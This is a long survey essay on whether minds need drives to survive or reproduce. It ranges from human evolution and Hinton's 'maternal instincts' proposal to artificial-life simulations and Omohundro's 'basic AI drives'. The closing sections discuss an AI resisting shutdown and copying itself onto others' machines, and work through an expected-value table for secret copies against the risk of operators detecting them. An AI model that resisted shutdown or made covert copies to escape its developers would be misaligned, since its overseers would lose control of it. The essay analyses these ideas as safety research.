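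In the commentary *Thank Your Intelligent Mother for Your Big Brain*, the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth (2016) raises several objections. She points out that humans do not fit the pattern in weaning, because children in traditional societies stop nursing at two and a half to three years, which is early for an ape of human size. Weaning age also doesn't measure the many years that children depend on adults afterward. Humans also have a long pregnancy for their size. Dunsworth thinks birth may come when the fetus needs more energy than the mother's body can supply, whatever the width of her pelvis. Chimpanzees support this idea, because their babies fit through the birth canal easily but are still born with only about 40% of their adult brain size, compared with 30% in humans.

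Her most important objection is that nobody has tested the theory's central assumption, that human children survive better because their parents are more intelligent. Piantadosi and Kidd cite lower infant mortality among better-educated mothers, but these mothers also tend to have more money and better medical care. Their theory is the most precise of the four, though they call it tentative.

### From human history to other minds

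Even if one of these theories were entirely right about humans, it would not show that every intelligence has to arise in the same way. The natural diamonds in jewellery formed under great heat and pressure deep inside the Earth, but factories now grow diamonds from gas in a few weeks. Someone who had studied only the natural stones might have thought diamonds could form in no other way. Studying only humans could lead to the same mistake about intelligence, because humans are a single case.

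The theories also depend on limits that apply to animals. Piantadosi and Kidd's loop works only if the infant's skull must pass through a birth canal, or perhaps if the mother's energy is limited. They point out that it cannot work in animals that lay eggs, because the skull can keep growing after the egg is laid. Yet crows and parrots are unusually intelligent, so they must have become intelligent without the loop, although their young also depend on their parents for a long time.

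Humphrey's ratchet is easier to apply to machines, since it requires only rivals that improve as the learner does. A machine can have such rivals without reproducing. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) became stronger than any human player by playing against itself.

To show that intelligence requires social reproduction, one would have to name something a mind needs that only social reproduction can provide. Some researchers think a machine must have bodily needs or reproduce, for reasons unrelated to human prehistory. The theories above cannot establish this. At most, they suggest that AI depends indirectly on human social reproduction, through the text it learns from.

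### What an upbringing does

Children could still need an upbringing for reasons that apply to any learner, such as needing time to learn while others keep them safe. Humphrey compared primate society to a "polytechnic school" whose pupils can experiment because they don't yet have to feed themselves.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik develops this idea in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020). Any learner must divide its time between exploring, which may turn up something better, and exploiting what it already knows. An animal that must find its own food risks going hungry while it explores. In Gopnik's view, evolution dealt with this problem by putting exploration first, so that children try out many unlikely ideas while adults provide for them, then become more efficient and less open-minded as they grow up.

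In an experiment by Lucas, Bridgers, Griffiths and Gopnik (2014), for example, four- and five-year-olds and adults watched a machine that lit up only when certain blocks were on it together. The children were more willing to conclude that a new set of blocks worked in combination, while the adults tended to keep looking for single blocks that worked alone. The experiment tested only one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show that children are better learners in general.

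The training process gives a language model protected time to learn. The model makes an enormous number of wrong predictions about text, and each one changes its weights only slightly. These errors don't endanger the model, so it needs no parent to protect it. An agent that learns by acting in the real world would need more protection, which developers can provide with a simulation or a restricted computer.

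Teaching is another function, and human text provides much of it. It contains explanations, arguments and worked examples from far more teachers than any child could meet. Developers add examples written for the purpose, in which someone carries out an instruction well. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) recall Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that engineers build a "child machine" and educate it instead of programming an adult mind directly.

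Children also learn norms, such as when to share and when to keep quiet. Text describes these norms, but also ways of breaking them. Developers therefore use human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the first model further to give answers that the second scores highly. Drechsler and Plump note that adversarial prompts can get around the resulting restrictions and that later training can weaken them, even unintentionally. They discuss a proposal by Aydin and colleagues called "model raising", which would put values into the training data from the start, present the data as first-person experience, and arrange it from simple to difficult.

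Attachment has no obvious equivalent in AI models. It keeps a small child close to its protectors, which a model does not need, but it also makes the child care what those people feel. Human feedback rewards a model for answers that people approve of, and a model could reliably produce such answers without caring about the people who gave the feedback. That lack of concern would matter little for whether a machine becomes intelligent, but it would matter a great deal for how an intelligent machine behaves.

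### Byrnes on social instincts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that attachment and similar motives will not appear in a brain-like AGI unless someone builds them in. By "brain-like" he means a system that learns roughly as the human brain does, by predicting what will happen and pursuing what it finds rewarding. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything from scratch over a lifetime. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that determine what feels good or bad. These circuits make people enjoy company, feel for others and dread contempt.

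Programmers could build the learning part and write their own rules for reward. If those rules rewarded only profit and new discoveries, for example, Byrnes expects the result to be highly capable and callous. He does not think that raising it in a loving human family could fix this, because what children take from an upbringing depends on what they are innately disposed to care about. His main evidence is that some psychopaths are intelligent, grew up among other people and understand others' feelings well, but are not moved by them.

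Some simulation results support the same conclusion. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes a study of *homeostatic* agents, simulated creatures that act to keep internal quantities, such as energy, near a set level. The agents did not help a partner just because they could observe its need. They helped only when that need counted as part of their own. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) proved that if neither a learner's goal nor the information it receives depends on what happens to others, it will learn exactly the same behaviour whether or not that behaviour harms them.

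These results support Byrnes's claim that concern for others has to come from somewhere, but not his view that human instincts are the best source. Byrnes has spent several years trying to find out how the relevant brain circuits work, but nobody yet knows. Human instincts also include jealousy, spite and a desire for status, which engineers would want to leave out. As an alternative, he considers giving an AGI carefully chosen goals that need not resemble human ones. His argument applies less directly to language models, since they learn much of their behaviour by imitating people, who have social instincts.

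### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, popularized a similar idea at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Rogelberg (2025) reported his reasoning in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Hinton expects intelligent agents to try to stay in existence and gain control, whatever their original goals, and doubts that people can dominate something cleverer than themselves. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He therefore argues that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" toward people, and says that AI will replace people if it doesn't parent them.

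A drive to care for others is different from a drive to make copies of oneself. Parental care evolved because it kept the parents' descendants alive, but adoptive parents also care for children who are not their descendants. In Hinton's analogy, people take the baby's place, and the AI needs no offspring. Wanting more copies of itself would not by itself give an AI a reason to protect anyone else, and such an AI might put its copies' need for computers ahead of human needs. Engineers could create this problem by mistake if they imitated animal parents too closely and made an AI care most for whatever resembles it.

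Several people immediately objected. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that Hinton had framed the issue wrongly and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI, preferred to aim for cooperation between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He had long argued for building fixed objectives into AI, including empathy and submission to humans, and compared these objectives to animal instincts.

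Li's objection is strong because Hinton does intend people to give up control. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), he prefers "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. People therefore could not remove such an AI if it were mistaken about what is good for them. Hinton's proposal also has no obvious point at which humanity would begin to make its own decisions, as children do when they grow up.

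Human maternal instincts are also less dependable than the comparison implies, so an AI would need a more reliable version. Hrdy's earlier book *Mother Nature* (1999) collects evidence that mothers' commitment to a newborn depends partly on their circumstances, and that some abandon infants when they lack support.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reverses the roles, with people as the parents. Developers would start with firm control and loosen it as the AI showed that it was developing cooperatively, and people would negotiate its principles with it. This leaves more room for human judgement, but an AI that expects to gain freedom this way has a reason to appear cooperative even if it is not.

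When Hinton was asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really", as Balogh reports. In June 2026, *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？*, from Taiwan's TechNews, reported that his proposal had set off a dispute among cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of entity or a tool for making predictions. In 2025 Hinton had expected most AI mothers to keep the instinct, because they would not want people to die. But by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, he questioned whether a protective disposition would last in a system that could rewrite its own code.

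Balogh's paper of November 2026 is an early attempt to build something of the kind, in a very small simulated world. A "mother" network trains a "child" network, which can earn rewards from a task of its own or bring water to thirsty people. If the water is poisoned, the child has to replace it first. Until it leaves, the mother network blocks harmful actions and teaches the child to judge how acceptable each action is.

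The child's judgement works as a veto. It first rules out unacceptable actions, and the child then chooses the most rewarding of those that remain. Balogh shows why a milder rule would fail. If the system only cut the value of a harmful action to a fifth, the child would still choose it whenever its reward was more than five times that of helping. With the veto, no reward is large enough to make the child choose an unacceptable action. In tests on water and on speech, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

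But the designers had listed in advance what counts as harm, and the child could not remove the veto. Its good behaviour therefore shows that a protected safeguard can survive further learning. Balogh leaves open whether the child would choose to keep the veto.

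## Does an artificial mind need a drive to survive or reproduce? Attempts since 1991

In Balogh's simulation, people decided in advance what the child should treat as harmful. In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman had left a similar decision to evolution. The creatures in their simulated world inherited their sense of what was good for them. Other researchers later built robots that had to find batteries and mates, and some rewarded simulated agents directly for spreading their genes. Several authors have argued that a machine without such needs can never have a humanlike mind.

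### Creatures that inherit their goals

Ackley and Littman's agents lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, explain that each agent had two small neural networks. The action network chose the agent's next move, and the evaluation network scored how good the agent's current situation was. Agents inherited the starting weights of both networks, with mutations. The action network changed as the agent learned, but the evaluation network stayed the same for life, so it worked as a set of inborn goals, such as being near food.

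The agent learned from the change in its own evaluation, E, between one step and the next:

r = E(now) − E(one step earlier)

In similar situations, an agent became more likely to repeat a move that had raised the evaluation, for example from 0.4 to 0.6, and less likely to repeat one that had lowered it. Agents that ran out of energy died, and those with enough could reproduce, either alone or by mixing genes with a neighbour. Ackley and Littman did not score the agents or pick the parents. An agent whose inborn goals drew it toward predators tended to die before it had any offspring.

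These agents had needs but no drive to reproduce. Their only actions were moves in four directions, so they could not choose to reproduce. Reproduction happened automatically once they had eaten enough.

Ackley and Littman measured how long populations lasted before dying out. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest, those that only learned lasted nearly as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The inborn goals also mattered less over time. In early generations, nearly all agents had similar genes for judging food to be good, while their genes for approaching it varied. Later, the genes for approaching food were similar and those for judging it varied. By then agents approached food by instinct and no longer had to learn to, so misjudging it did less harm.

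The original study reported few of its settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent. They also tried agents that used two adjustable if-then rules in place of each neural network. The table gives the average number of time steps a population survived, up to a limit of 2,000.

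| | Neural networks | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps, longer than the neural agents that evolved without learning. Neural agents lasted about 60 steps longer when evolution was added to learning, and about 200 steps longer when rules replaced their networks. The runs were probably too short for evolution to have much effect, since Ackley and Littman had followed some populations for millions of steps. Over the period tested, though, an agent's design mattered more than whether it inherited its goals.

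### Robots that look for batteries and mates

In 2005, Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe described a project with real robots called "Cyber Rodents". Doya regards emotion as a mechanism for staying alive and reproducing, and he wanted to see what a robot with the same two needs would require. The robots were 22 centimetres long and had wheels, a camera, an infrared port and a magnetic jaw for latching onto battery packs. They could not build new robots, so they reproduced in software by exchanging "genes" over infrared. These genes were lists of numbers that affected how a robot behaved and learned.

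In one early experiment, the genes set how fast a robot learned and how much it explored. A program counted the batteries each robot caught and copied the genes of the best ones. *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2007) removed this central selection. Its robots could have offspring only by mating, in which two robots exchanged genes, and a mating was more likely to produce offspring for a robot with more energy. Because there were so few robots, each one hosted a group of virtual individuals that took turns controlling it. Elfwing and colleagues ran the evolution in simulation and then transferred the results to two real robots.

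Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, simulated four such robots in an arena 2.5 metres square, with between 4 and 16 batteries. An individual lived for 288 seconds and learned from scratch how to catch batteries and mate. Five of its 51 genes determined when it did each. Another 42 set small additional rewards that helped it learn, much as hearing "warmer" and "colder" helps a child find a hidden object.

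After 1,000 generations, two types of robot had emerged, which behaved differently when they could see both a battery and the back of another robot. "Foragers" went for the battery, while "trackers" with enough energy followed the other robot and waited for it to turn around, since robots had to face each other to mate. In the clearest case, trackers spent 21.5% of their lives waiting and foragers 0.6%. Foragers did best when they were rare, because they relied on others to do the waiting. The mixture was stable at about one forager to three trackers. Individuals in that mixture had about 20 offspring each, compared with about 16 in a population of foragers alone.

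Unlike Ackley and Littman's agents, these robots had a motive connected with reproduction. The designers gave them one point for catching a battery and one for mating, even if the mating produced no offspring. The robots therefore had a reason to seek mates but not descendants, which is roughly how Pinker describes animals. The motive led to behaviour, such as waiting behind another robot, that would be useless to a robot rewarded only for catching batteries. Elfwing and Doya did not test whether the motive made the robots better at anything other than feeding and mating.

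### Which rewards serve an agent best

*On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) criticizes most work on artificial survival, on the ground that researchers wrote the rewards by hand and had no guarantee that an agent pursuing them would survive. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto had already offered a more systematic approach in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They separated an agent's fitness, which is what its designer or evolution cares about, from its reward, which is what the agent itself learns to pursue. The best reward function, R*, is the one that produces the fittest agents:

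R* = argmax over R of the average of F(h)

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns by pursuing the reward R, F(h) is its fitness over that life, and "argmax" means the R that makes the average largest.

Singh, Lewis and Barto searched many possible reward functions and found that the best one was often not fitness itself, a result that *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) also describes. In one of their tasks, food and water were in different places and an agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. The best reward function also rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, although drinking did not count toward its fitness. An agent rewarded only for eating had to discover by luck that it should drink first.

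The same reasoning suggests that a drive to have offspring is often a poor way to get them. Offspring arrive only after a long series of acts, and an agent can rarely tell which acts helped. Food and mates come sooner, so an agent can more easily learn how to get them. Simulations in which rewards evolve are based on the same idea. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents inherit mutated versions of their parents' rewards for eating and moving, and agents whose rewards suit the environment leave more descendants.

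Some researchers have nevertheless built something close to a literal wish for descendants into artificial agents. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) rewarded agents for the survival and copying of their genes, including copies carried by relatives. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes, among other rewards, one that increases with each birth and decreases with each death by the fraction of genes the agent shares with that individual. For example, an agent gains 0.75 when a relative with three quarters of its genes is born, and loses 0.75 if that relative dies.

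In two simple worlds, the agents that Abrantes and colleagues trained were better at surviving and spreading their genes than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. The simulation had to count the agents' genes to reward them, and Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward can exist only in a simulation. The drive to reproduce made the agents better at reproducing, which is what they were rewarded for, but this is not evidence that it would make them better at arithmetic or conversation.

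### The claims of need

Abrantes and colleagues still expect people to reach human-like AI by imitating evolution, because evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. In *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* (2019), Doya and Taniguchi similarly propose that agents learn to survive and reproduce before people give them specific tasks. They admit that this is an indirect approach to any well-defined task, but call it "the most certain way" to build autonomous agents with human-level flexibility.

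Sencer Yeralan makes the strongest claim about reproduction itself. In his editorial *A biological lens on artificial general intelligence and consciousness* (2025), he conjectures that self-replication is necessary for human-like intelligence and perhaps for consciousness. He observes that reproduction shaped nearly all the animals that people consider intelligent. In his view, machines that cannot copy themselves without human help are outside Darwinian evolution and will remain "toys" unless they help people survive and reproduce.

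Most of this argument is about whether a kind of machine will last, which has little to do with whether it can think. Mules cannot have offspring and would die out without horses and donkeys, but that does not make them less intelligent than horses. Yeralan could reply that mules descend from long lines of animals that did reproduce. But requiring a history of reproduction is much weaker than requiring the ability to reproduce, because the machine itself would not have to reproduce.

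Two other proposals concern only survival and don't require the machine to reproduce or want to. *AGI Needs Hunger*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICLR, accepts that current AI systems reason and plan impressively but calls them "fundamentally unmotivated". It argues that AGI will need an "artificial hunger", an internal need for energy that it must keep satisfying. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued along related lines in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Living bodies keep temperature, energy and other conditions within safe limits, and Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mind's register of how well this is going. They propose robots made of soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, which would have to look after themselves and might come to care about what they do.

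These authors disagree partly because they mean different things when they call a drive necessary. A machine might need such a drive in order to solve hard problems, to have motivation of its own rather than carry out instructions, or to be conscious or alive.

### Ability

In 2026 AI models solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses two of them in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which dates from 2002, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many problems, improving even slightly on the approximate solutions that standard methods give is "NP-hard", which nearly all experts take to mean that no computer can do it efficiently. OpenAI also proved that random numbers give no extra power to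 a computer with very little memory, a result known as L = BPL. Developers train such models to predict text and to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, and no known part of the training rewards a model for having copies or offspring.

These proofs show that very difficult and original reasoning is possible without a drive to reproduce, but not that AGI is, because a machine can be brilliant at mathematics without being generally intelligent. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires such a drive would have to name an ability that the drive provides and other training cannot. Doya and Taniguchi point out that children learn from far less data than machines do, but they offer no evidence that this is because children descend from organisms that had to reproduce.

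Reproduction can help produce abilities. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021), programs that controlled a simulated running body had to cover ground to stay alive and copy themselves. They evolved a gait so good that they stopped dying. Ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error according to a score, produced a comparable gait, so reproduction was not the only way to get the skill.

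The best reply on behalf of Yeralan and others is that language models learned from text written by people, who do reproduce. Evolution gave people the brains to write, and human needs determined what they found worth writing about. This is true, so language models are not examples of intelligence arising with no reproducing organisms anywhere in its past. Such an example may be impossible on Earth, since organisms that reproduce designed every computer.

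But a bicycle also has makers who reproduce, so having such makers doesn't show that a thing must reproduce or want to. The reply therefore supports the claim that machine intelligence depended on human reproduction, but not the claim that engineers must give a machine its own drive. Human text might also pass on something of the drive itself, since it is full of people who long for children, although a model that learns to write convincingly about that longing does not necessarily share it.

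### Getting the benefits without the drive

Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes curious behaviour from the drive behind it in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He expects an effective AI to investigate surprises, but it could do so purely because an unexplained result might ruin its plans. He treats survival the same way. An AI with no fear of death can still reject a plan in which a truck hits it, because it could not then finish its task.

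Applied to reproduction, the argument is that people can provide a model with what reproduction provides for animals, without the model having to want anything. Reproduction preserves animals' traits after they die, and a backup of the weights can do that for a model. It also provides more individuals to share the work, and an operator can temporarily run more copies of a model. Finally, it lets a species improve over generations, while developers improve models by training new versions, which doesn't require the old model to take part.

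In reply to Soares, one reader argued that a superintelligent planner might be able to reason its way to curious behaviour, but would first have to become superintelligent. A built-in drive to explore helps a learner long before it can plan, so the reader expects powerful AI to have one by default. The writer Gwern disputes this in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, arguing that curiosity is useful only in some circumstances and that a plant, for example, has no use for it. Machines that pool their experience can often explore well enough by occasionally trying random actions, and they can learn from videos of people's mistakes without repeating them. Soares allows that an AI might develop something vaguely like a human drive.

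Whether or not the objection holds for curiosity, it is weaker for reproduction. Training tends to reinforce exploration because exploring gives a learner information that improves its later performance. Having a copy of itself does not ordinarily improve a learner's score in training unless its developers have made copying part of the task.

### When something else does the copying

A developer can use evolution without programs that reproduce themselves. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes an experiment with 100 simulated animals, each controlled by a neural network, that searched a grid for food. At the end of their lives, a program ranked them by how much they had eaten. It made five copies of each of the best 20, changed five randomly chosen weights in every copy, and started the next generation. Over the generations the animals became better at finding food,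 although they had no way to reproduce themselves.

Engineers have used the same arrangement on harder problems. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to a computer program, and separate software tests the new versions and keeps the best for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, from 1969.

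Ray (1995), who created Tierra, argues in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* that selection by a fixed rule "can never be as creative as natural selection", because the programs cannot discover ways of succeeding that the programmer never considered. Tierra's parasites are evidence for this, since no programmer would have thought to select for them. But the freedom of natural selection can also be a drawback for someone who wants intelligence. Programs left to find their own ways of succeeding may evolve to be shorter, as Ray's did, and an engineer can use a fixed rule to select against that.

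### Motivation of its own

*AGI Needs Hunger* makes a stronger argument about motivation. A model that acts only on request has no reason to do anything once the request is complete, but an agent that must find energy always has something to do. Hunger also helps the agent prioritize, for example by giving it a reason to stop exploring when its battery is low.

Other inner standards can serve some of the same purposes as hunger. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards that an agent calculates entirely from what it observes during its life, without an outside score, such as a reward for finding something it could not predict. Each such reward tends to fail in particular ways. For example, an agent that seeks surprise can get stuck in front of a screen showing random noise, which it will never learn to predict. The paper suggests combining several rewards so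 that they correct each other, and considers whether limited energy in the environment might also help. On this view, hunger is useful for self-directed behaviour but not necessary.

A harder question is whether motives that an engineer installs can be the machine's own. Man and Damasio ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that engineers supply the rewards in AI, while evolution ultimately supplies them in animals. But an engineer would have to install artificial hunger too. If a motive that comes from outside cannot be one's own, then human hunger is not one's own either, because nobody chooses to have it. If it can, an installed interest in mathematics could be as much the machine's own as an installed need for electricity.

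Man and Damasio would probably answer that needs differ from interests because failing to meet them has consequences for the agent itself. A robot can neglect mathematics and keep running, but it stops if it neglects its battery. This is a good reason to think that needs make some things matter to an agent in a way that nothing matters to a calculator. But it supports a need to stay in working order, not a need to reproduce, since animals still get hungry after they have finished breeding.

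Doya and Taniguchi apply both needs to software, but only by broadening what "survival" and "reproduction" mean. They say a software agent survives if people continue to use it and reproduces if its copies multiply. By this definition, any popular phone app survives and reproduces. Either such apps have what Doya and Taniguchi think intelligence should be built on, which is implausible, or what matters is some inner need that the definition leaves out.

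### Consciousness and life

Whether a machine must reproduce to be alive depends mostly on the definition of life. Ray's definition requires self-replication and open-ended evolution, so it excludes any machine that doesn't reproduce. But he also imagined a machine that met neither condition yet was intelligent enough to take part as an equal in a debate about what life is, and he did not think he could deny that something in it was alive. He concluded that it is more useful to ask which properties of life a system has than to argue over whether to call it alive.

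There is presumably a fact about whether a machine feels anything, so whether it is conscious is not just a matter of definition. Man and Damasio give a reason to think that consciousness is related to having a body that must regulate itself. If feelings register how well a body is doing, a system with nothing at stake may have nothing to feel. Other theories tie consciousness to how a brain processes information and would allow it in a machine with no needs. Nobody has a test that could settle the dispute, so Man and Damasio may be right that feeling requires self-regulation.

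Yeralan's version is much less plausible. People who cannot have children, and people who have never wanted any, are as conscious as everyone else, so a person's consciousness cannot depend on the ability or the drive to reproduce. He could still argue that consciousness arises only in beings with an evolutionary past, and he does ask whether subjective experience could exist without evolutionary pressures. Every being known to be conscious has such a past, but so does every being known to digest food, and chemists can break down food in a flask, so the shared past does not show that consciousness requires one.

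## Copying oneself as a means to other goals: the argument since 2008

Soares's AI doesn't fear death, but it avoids the truck because being hit would stop it from finishing its task. A machine with no wish for offspring could copy itself for a similar reason. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in a paper and talk called "The Basic AI Drives" at the first conference on artificial general intelligence in March 2008.

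### The chess robot

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk, Omohundro (2009) used a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless. He predicted that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being switched off, steal resources, and break into other machines to copy itself.

The robot does whatever it expects to lead to the most chess. It can't play after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Copies on other machines could carry on if the original stopped, and in the meantime they could play games of their own. Because its goal is only about chess, the robot gives no weight to the owners of those machines. It doesn't want copies for their own sake and would make none if they did not lead to more chess.

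Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, treats copying mainly as protection. He expects systems to spread their copies out because damage usually strikes one place at a time. He adds that several copies may achieve more than one, depending on the goal. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly opposes them. In *The basic AI drives in one sentence* (2016), a post on his website, Self-Aware Systems, he wrote that an agent that wants to play good chess should try to copy itself if doing so would let it play more good chess. Most of the dispute since then has been about how often copying itself would help an agent achieve its goal.

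The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the argument more carefully and called it instrumental convergence. He argues that a few means, such as staying in existence, keeping one's goals and acquiring resources, would help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thinks the word "drive" misleadingly suggests an inner urge, since people can have good reasons to do something, such as file a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

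Copying affects two items on Bostrom's list, though it is not on the list itself. A software agent that can duplicate itself has less reason to protect any particular running copy, as long as something with its goals continues. An agent that wanted resources from space could launch a single self-reproducing probe, known as a von Neumann probe, whose descendants would collect the resources.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, raised the early objection that chess programs do not work this way. They search only among chess moves, it argued, so the goal of winning really belongs to the programmers. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which cannot consider copying themselves because copying is not a chess move. But copying is a possible action for an AI agent that can run commands on a computer,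 and Omohundro had that kind of system in mind.

It is also unclear how many goals would give an agent a reason to copy itself. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study rational agents whose desires are selected at random. He found that such agents would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping their present desires. This is a much weaker result than showing that nearly every agent would make those choices, and making a spare copy is only one of many ways to leave less to chance.

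### What a copy is worth

Copies can provide labour. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a team of 45 agents, all running the same model, that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. People started these agents, so this was not self-copying, but it gives some idea of what copies can do. The team found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the team's findings were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, the team and the separate agents found a similar number of flaws per token, so the team's extra results there came mostly from using more computing.

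Other tasks are harder to divide. When Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together, a smaller share of their contributions made it into the common program as the teams grew, and the decline was steep for two older models. Copies can also interfere with each other. In one run of another experiment, agents that shared a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

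The value of copies as insurance is easier to calculate. Suppose an agent succeeds if at least one instance of it, counting the original, is still running when the work is due. Each instance has a chance p of lasting that long, independently of the others. With n instances,

P(at least one survives) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.5, the chance with four instances is 1 − 0.0625, or about 0.94. The first copy raises the chance by 25 percentage points, the second by 12.5 and the third by about 6, so each copy adds half as much as the one before.

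Now suppose that success is worth 100 points and that each copy costs 10 points in hardware and effort. Suppose also that every act of copying carries a 20% risk that the operators notice and shut everything down. The expected value is then

100 · (1 − 0.5^n) · 0.8^(n − 1) − 10 · (n − 1)

| Instances, counting the original | Chance that at least one survives, if nobody notices | Value with copying costs only | Value with costs and the risk of detection |
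|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 65 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 67.5 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 63.8 | 18 |

If the only drawback of copies is the resources they use, the agent does best with two. If copies also carry a risk of detection, the first brings no gain and any more leave the agent worse off. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that an agent can have a use for copies and still be better off without them.

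The calculation also assumes that instances fail independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance of something that would stop them all, such as a legal order or a shared flaw. Each instance could still have an even chance of surviving overall, but the chance that at least one of four survives would be only about 70%, and adding more copies could not raise it above that. Omohundro's advice to spread copies out helps against a fire in one building, but not against a mistake that every copy makes. Anthropic found that instances of one model tend to act alike. In one experiment, 18 out of 30 agents gave a branch of their project the same name.

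A copy may also stop sharing the original's goal, for example because someone retrains it or gives it new instructions. Suppose this happens to one copy in five, and that such a copy does 100 points of damage to the original's goal if it survives. Leaving detection aside, the first copy then adds 20 points instead of 25. But making it subtracts 10 points and the possible damage subtracts another 10 on average, so the agent gains nothing by making it.

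An agent often does not need a copy of itself as insurance. A ten-minute task will usually be over before anything goes wrong. The developer of a language model keeps backups of the model's weights and can restart it after a crash, so a secret copy would protect the model's goal mainly against the developer. The argument for copying as insurance is therefore strongest when an agent has a goal that its developer would try to block. The argument that copies provide extra labour is strongest for open-ended goals, such as winning as many chess games as possible, because there are always more games for another copy to play.

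### Goals about "me"

The argument so far assumes that the original and its copy want the same outcome. That is true if the goal is "there should be coffee on the desk", which either of them can achieve for both, but not if the goal refers to the agent itself. If an agent's goal is "I should be the world's top-ranked chess player", an exact copy has the same goal, but "I" now refers to the copy. Only one of them can be ranked first, and the copy would be the original's most dangerous rival because it plays exactly as well.

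An agent with a goal like this would do better to build a helper that wants the original to win. Omohundro calls such helpers proxy agents and mentions them as an alternative to copies. But a helper with a different goal is not a copy in the full sense, so an agent that made only helpers would not be reproducing.

Survival is also a goal about oneself if the agent wants its own running process to continue. A copy on another machine does not help that process continue, just as having an identical twin does not keep a person alive. A copy would help an agent that wanted its weights or its goals to survive.

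Omohundro expects a system that has been copied to keep protecting itself even when its goal is impersonal, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's, including its copies'.

### Zador, LeCun and the coffee robot

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun argued against the idea that intelligent machines would want to survive and dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argue that intelligence does not supply the goal. Animals got their instincts for survival and reproduction through natural selection, which AI systems did not go through, so AI systems had no need to evolve such instincts. They also point out that orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet live largely alone, and the females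 do not seek dominance.

LeCun had already told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger, power, reproduction and self-preservation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, thought this missed the point. A robot with the single goal of fetching coffee, he said, "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to preserve itself even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

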